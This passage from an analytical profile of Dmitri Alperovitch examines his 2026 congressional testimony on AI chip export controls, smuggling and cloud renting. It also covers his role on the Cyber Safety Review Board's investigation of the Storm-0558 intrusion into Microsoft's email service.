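Alperovitch went further for companies with military ties. He told the committee that the Defense Department had designated Tencent, the Chinese internet company, a "Military End User", and that nobody should supply such a company with electronics of any type. But his footnote cites the department's list of "Chinese military companies", published in January 2025 under section 1260H of a defence law, which mainly restricts whom the Pentagon itself may do business with. The Commerce Department keeps the list of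 military end users, which triggers export licensing. Because the Commerce list is not exhaustive, Tencent could still meet the definition of a military end user, but the list he cited does not establish that it does.

His broader legal argument does not depend on the designation. Chinese law can compel any company in China to help the military and intelligence services, so a chip sold to a civilian firm could end up serving them. That is a fair reason for caution about powerful chips, but it shows only what Beijing could demand, and the same reasoning would apply to nearly any useful product.

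### Penalties, machines and chip tracking

In the rest of his testimony, Alperovitch proposed ways to prevent evasion of a ban, beginning with penalties. Criminal cases are slow and require a high standard of proof, so he wanted the government to make more use of civil penalties. It could fine a company, revoke its right to export, bar it from government contracts or name it publicly.

Alperovitch also argued that a ban on finished chips achieves little if China can buy the equipment to make its own. He supported the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on that equipment, and wanted controls to cover deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Huawei had used these machines to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation. He said this should have surprised nobody, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had shown in 2019 that it was possible.

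China's imports of such equipment rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to a record $51.1 billion in 2025. The American share fell from 23% to 9%, though American sales still grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. The figures support his main point that the United States cannot do this without the Netherlands and Japan. If they would not cooperate, he wanted Washington to be willing to use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

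To curb smuggling, he backed the Chip Security Act and its proposal for checking where chips are. He stressed that this would be an investigative tool and could not switch a chip off. He had also proposed his own method, which needs neither a GPS receiver nor communications hardware inside the chip, but he did not explain it in the testimony. In one approach engineers have suggested, a trusted server sends a request and times the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond must come from a machine less than 150 kilometres away.

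Alperovitch listed four recent prosecutions to show the scale of the problem, but they are less alike than he suggested. One concerned a former Google engineer who stole documents about chip design, a theft that no location check would have caught. The other three were smuggling cases, and more than nine-tenths of the money in them comes from the Super Micro indictment, whose allegations were still unproven when he testified.

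He also wanted action against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Someone can send millions of questions to an American model through fake accounts and use the replies to improve a cheaper model. He asked Congress to direct the FBI to work with AI companies to find and prosecute the people behind such accounts. This concern is in tension with his first premise, because if a rival can copy part of a model's ability through its outputs, chips are not the only thing holding that rival back.

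Companies can also get around a chip ban through cloud computing, by renting chips without importing them. Alperovitch cited plans by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean cloud firm. He wanted cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must.

A scandal later in the year showed why he needed this measure as well as location checks. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Megaspeed's suppliers needed no licence because on paper it was not Chinese. Investigators suspect that it supplied computing power to Chinese customers. Location checks would not detect this, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip that stays in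 Malaysia.

In November 2026 Alperovitch wrote on X that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had "almost certainly" known about and supported Megaspeed's diversion of computing power to Chinese laboratories. He inferred this from Huang's personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive and his view that Huang was no fool, which is much weaker evidence than he used to identify hackers. Huang told the Senate that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and McGuire writes that investigators have yet to determine what Nvidia knew.

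Alperovitch's last subject was older chips, which the industry calls "foundational" or "legacy" chips. He said at the hearing that an iPhone has three advanced chips and 150 foundational ones, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. China aims for 56% of the global semiconductor market by 2030. He warned that if China came to dominate the older types, it would control a "semiconductor Strait of Hormuz" and could cut off supplies in retaliation for the controls he was recommending. He proposed tariffs on Chinese chips inside finished products and an early-warning system for overproduction.

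### Does it all come down to compute?

The first premise leaves out algorithms, the methods a laboratory uses to train and run its models. A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer chips, so a country short of chips can make up part of the shortfall with clever researchers.

Algorithms and chips are hard to separate, however. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on chips, so a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas. It can also serve more customers. Unlike chips, though, algorithms can reach other countries through published papers or people who know them. Alperovitch rightly treated compute as a serious constraint, but he dismissed talent too quickly.

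The consultancy Rhodium Group has estimated how much difference policy could make. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad. They modelled two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese firms could rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington would enforce limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw licences for the H200, an older Nvidia chip. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how quickly China learns to make its own chips:

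| American policy | US lead if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with renting through US companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter, with H200 licences withdrawn | 17 times | 5 times |

These projections stop in 2030, but they bear on the common objection that controls backfire by pushing China to build its own industry. Even if strict controls led to fast Chinese production and loose ones to slow production, the projected American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. On these numbers, this effect could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but would not turn it into a loss. The projections also support Alperovitch's emphasis on chipmaking machines, because the speed of Chinese production makes such a difference under strict controls.

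His second premise is harder to test. Rhodium Group treats AI self-improvement as a spectrum, because laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. Models that build their successors with no human help are not yet possible but may be getting close. The consultancy considers the fundamental question of the debate to be whether that stage would give the leader a decisive advantage or only a gradual one.

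Another witness at the April hearing, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubted that China was running the same race. He wrote in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that Chinese policymakers do not aim at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, and described a broad effort that runs from chips to practical applications. If he is right, talk of a finish line misdescribes Beijing's policy, and the claim that the whole contest depends on who crosses one threshold first is weaker. There would still be a risk of China getting there first, since Chinese companies may have bolder goals than their government, and a country can benefit from a breakthrough it did not plan.

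### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia argued for selling on commercial and strategic grounds. Huang said in an April 2026 podcast that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). People who share that view argue that selling American chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent and gives Washington leverage, while a ban pushes them towards Chinese suppliers.

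Alperovitch scorned this argument, saying that nobody in 1962 would have sold rockets to Moscow in the "ridiculous" hope of getting the Soviets "addicted" to American space technology. The comparison proves little, because the Soviet Union already had excellent rockets and was not a vast commercial market for American ones. In his own warning about older chips, he also assumes that dependence on a foreign supplier gives that supplier power, and if Beijing could gain leverage that way, Washington presumably could too.

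He could have based a better reply on what happened after Washington allowed sales. In December 2025 the Commerce Department began approving licences again, and by May it had cleared more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. The records were marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

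ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after Beijing issued import licences case by case. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By then Chinese chips had taken much of the home market.

So Chinese companies wanted the chips, and their government rationed them. An American seller cannot create dependence if the buyer's government is determined to prevent it. Huang's supporters can answer that years of American controls had made Beijing wary, and there is no way to test whether it would have been wary without them. But Beijing is wary now, and a few more sales are unlikely to change that. The rationing also qualifies Alperovitch's claim that China will do "whatever it takes" to close the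 gap in chips, since Beijing accepted slower access to good ones for the sake of its own industry.

### The bills and the sales in December 2026

Nvidia has stopped the licensed sales anyway. Under Huang's arrangement with President Trump, the H200s passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). On 17 November, days after Huang resigned, acting chief executive Colette Kress said the company would sell no more, although Washington has not banned H200 sales.

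The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule that does much of what Alperovitch wanted on cloud computing. It stops Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the AI chips they are barred from buying. McGuire adds that exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that the rule makes it harder for Chinese shell companies to have chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

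Congress is close to passing the three bills that Alperovitch supported in April. Its leaders have agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes what the bills would do. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and require companies to get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

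McGuire expects all three bills to pass by the end of the year, and writes that the MATCH Act would ban exports to China of the Dutch company ASML's advanced DUV machines. Alperovitch's influence is hard to separate from that of the bills' many other supporters, including the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. Even if the bills pass, he will not get the permanent ban he asked for, because the Commerce Department could still license H200s and the Blackwell ban could lapse after 18 months.

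Beijing has denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). None of the three bills would protect the United States against the retaliation Alperovitch fears most, a cut in supplies of older chips.

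## What did he do on the US Cyber Safety Review Board?

While he was building Silverado, Alperovitch advised the government part-time. He had already been a special adviser to the Defense Department when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in February 2022 and made him one of its first members. A month later he joined the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which advises the head of the department. He stayed on the CSRB for almost three years and was deputy chair for its best-known review, which covered a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

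### An investigator without powers

President Biden had ordered the board's creation in May 2021, modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Incidents could be assigned to it by the secretary of homeland security or the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian government networks. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* dates the board's establishment to September 2021, some months before its public launch.

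Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the board, described how it worked in a podcast interview, Pell, Silvers and Patja's *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (2024). About half the members were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the rest came from industry. Silvers said that companies, police and regulators investigate hacks for their own narrow purposes, while the board was meant to find lessons for everyone. It could not fine anyone or demand documents, and in one early review some of the victim companies declined to help.

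The board's first report, in July 2022, dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many other programs. The second, in 2023, examined Lapsus$, a gang that broke into large companies and extorted them.

In August 2023 DHS asked the Cyber Safety Review Board for a third review, of the Microsoft intrusion. Alperovitch signed the foreword to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) as "Deputy Chair". The DHS press release, which Dissent (2024) reposted in *Cyber Safety Review Board Releases Report on Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*, calls him "Acting Deputy Chair". The second title is more exact, since he was filling in for Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, who stood aside because Google competes with Microsoft. CISA's director reappointed Adkins as deputy chair in May 2024, according to an announcement republished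 by Public (2024).

### How the hackers read the mail

When someone logs in to a mailbox through a web browser, the provider checks the password and issues a token, which is data the mail server will accept in place of the password. The provider signs each token with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. Anyone with the key can therefore make working tokens for other people without knowing their passwords.

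Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. The company replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after the process led to a major cloud outage. It had no alarm to alert staff that an old key was still valid.

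A consumer key also should not have opened a government department's mailbox. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys through one shared service, but it had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. With the old key and this flaw, the hackers could get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

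They used this access sparingly, presumably to avoid notice. From mid-May 2023, and perhaps earlier, they read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and Don Bacon, a congressman active on Taiwan issues. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, around the time the secretary of state was preparing to visit Beijing.

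The State Department's security staff detected anomalies on 15 June, before Microsoft did. The next day an alert they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which the Commerce Department did not have. Microsoft later turned the log on for Commerce but could not recreate the missing entries, so the department never got a complete picture of what had happened.

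Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. According to the board, Microsoft realised on 26 June that they were forging tokens. The board also wrote that Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with discovering the key's use two days later.

The effort to warn victims also went badly. Bacon received an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. He didn't learn what had happened until the FBI told him a month later.

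### The missing explanation

The board could not establish how or when Storm-0558 got the key, because Microsoft did not know. The company drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption, and was still working through them nine months later.

In September 2023, Microsoft had published an apparent explanation of how the hackers got the key. It said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump, that contained the key. According to Microsoft, staff then moved the file to a less protected part of the network, where the hackers probably found it using an engineer's account.

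In 2021 the group did compromise the account of an engineer who worked for Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the engineer's device was already infected when it connected to the corporate network. But Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key, and it has no direct evidence that the 2021 intrusion led to the 2023 one. It is therefore only a hypothesis that the group broke into the corporate network and stole the key there, though some accounts present it as fact.

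Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that its post was wrong, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. It had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, reasoning that customers who believed Microsoft had found the flaw would also believe it had fixed it. This is the most persuasive passage on Microsoft's culture, because an old system could hardly explain why the company left a known error on its website for months.

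### The verdict on Microsoft

The board published its report on 2 April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

The first conclusion follows from Microsoft's own account. If the company had retired the 2016 key on schedule, the hackers could not have used it in 2023, no matter how they got it. The second conclusion needs more support because any large company makes mistakes, so the board compared Microsoft with its competitors. Google, for instance, records many of the tokens it issues and can reject one it has no record of, even if the signature is valid. Amazon and Oracle limit what any single key can do.

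Google told the board that it had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, which Alperovitch had investigated in 2010. The board found that other cloud companies had redesigned their login systems because of the Aurora attacks. On this view, Microsoft had more than a decade's warning. The comparison between Microsoft and its competitors is somewhat less well supported than the findings about the key, however, because the evidence on the competitors came largely from their own briefings. The board also compiled its list of good practices from several companies, and said only that at least one major provider used each practice.

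The board also cited a breach that it did not investigate. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, and CrowdStrike calls Cozy Bear, had got into its corporate email. The group later gained access to some of Microsoft's source code.

The board made 25 recommendations, none of them binding. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan, with dates, for reforming security, and to consider delaying new features until they had made substantial progress. It said all cloud companies should replace keys automatically and often, give customers security logs at no extra charge, and correct false statements promptly. It also asked CISA to check each year which protections the big providers had adopted. CISA would publish the results and name any company that refused to answer, which was a clever way to put pressure on companies that sell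 to the government.

Security professionals broadly praised the report, according to TechTarget's *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report on Microsoft breach*. Microsoft did not fight it, and according to Silvers, the company agreed to carry out every recommendation the board had made to it. Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the board finished. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June that security would become part of performance reviews across the company (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*).

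Rob Joyce, who had represented the National Security Agency on the board, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to fix old systems (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). This evidence is mostly promises and early impressions. It shows that the report got the attention of Microsoft's leaders, but not that the company became harder to hack.

### A competitor in the deputy's chair?

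CrowdStrike, which Alperovitch co-founded, competes with Microsoft in security software and was one of the 20 organisations the board consulted. The board's list of members gives his affiliation as Silverado and does not mention CrowdStrike, so a reader could finish the report without learning of his connection to the company.

Private-sector members had to disclose every asset and source of income to DHS, and its ethics lawyers then decided who should withdraw from a review. Members served in a personal capacity and could not share what they learned with their employers. Silvers told Pell and colleagues that Adkins and "a handful" of others withdrew from the Microsoft review, leaving twelve members.

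Adkins still worked for Google, but Alperovitch had left CrowdStrike in 2020. A founder can keep shares long after leaving, however, and Silvers did not say whether Alperovitch had any during the review. Without knowing that, nobody outside the department can judge whether the lawyers were right to let him take part.

He has had other business interests in the industry. He has chaired the board of Automox, which helps companies keep their computers updated, and in 2019 he joined the board of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems. He has also been a board observer at Sublime Security, an email security company whose work is the closest of the three to the subject of the review.

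There are good reasons to doubt that any of this distorted the findings. Eight of the twelve members were federal officials, and the most damaging facts came from Microsoft. The company could have contested a report slanted by a competitor, but it accepted the recommendations. Any bias would most likely have affected the comparison that favored other cloud providers, a group that does not include CrowdStrike.

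The officials on the board also had conflicts of interest, though these attracted less notice. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all had seats on the board and were among the organisations it questioned. The board harshly criticised Microsoft for charging for important logs, but did not ask in its findings why the Commerce Department had not bought them.

In Congress, the debate was mainly about what would happen if the board became more powerful. DHS had asked lawmakers to establish the board in law and let it subpoena evidence. Silvers said some lawmakers wondered what it would mean for someone from a private company to have that power. He proposed that only federal members vote on subpoenas, and that approval require more than a simple majority. That would have answered the objection about subpoenas, but private members would still have helped choose the questions and write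 the conclusions.

### Dismissal in the middle of an investigation

Stephanie Pell, who interviewed Silvers, pointed out that a later president could abandon the board, since it rested only on Biden's order. Eight months later, on the day Donald Trump returned to office (20 January 2025), the acting head of DHS ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's.

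The memo did not mention the CSRB. It referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", and an unnamed senior official later accused advisory committees of pushing agendas that undermined the department's mission, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Alperovitch's spokesperson declined to comment.

The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that broke into at least nine American telecoms companies and the systems they use to carry out wiretaps for the authorities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the board was "deep into" this work. But a dismissed member, who would have known better, said in Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that it was still at an early stage. Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, thought any successors would probably have to start again.

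In a conference speech that spring, Alperovitch called the old board's model unsustainable and said that the board needed full-time members and more independence. He considered its place within DHS itself a conflict of interest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the telecoms companies had worried about giving the board information because they feared it would pass the data to CISA. Full-time members would also have eased the problem that his own appointment raised, since they would presumably have had to give up their other jobs.

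Democratic senators objected more directly to the dismissals. Within days, they complained in a letter that the dismissals had damaged the Salt Typhoon investigation (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). In May 2025, four senators urged DHS to bring the board back (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). They credited the board with a review of the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation discovered in 2020, but it never published one.

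There is no sign that DHS has revived the board, although some speaker biographies still list Alperovitch as a member. Lawmakers have proposed replacements, and a board created by Congress would be harder for a president to abolish with a memo. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Two months later, during a run of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).
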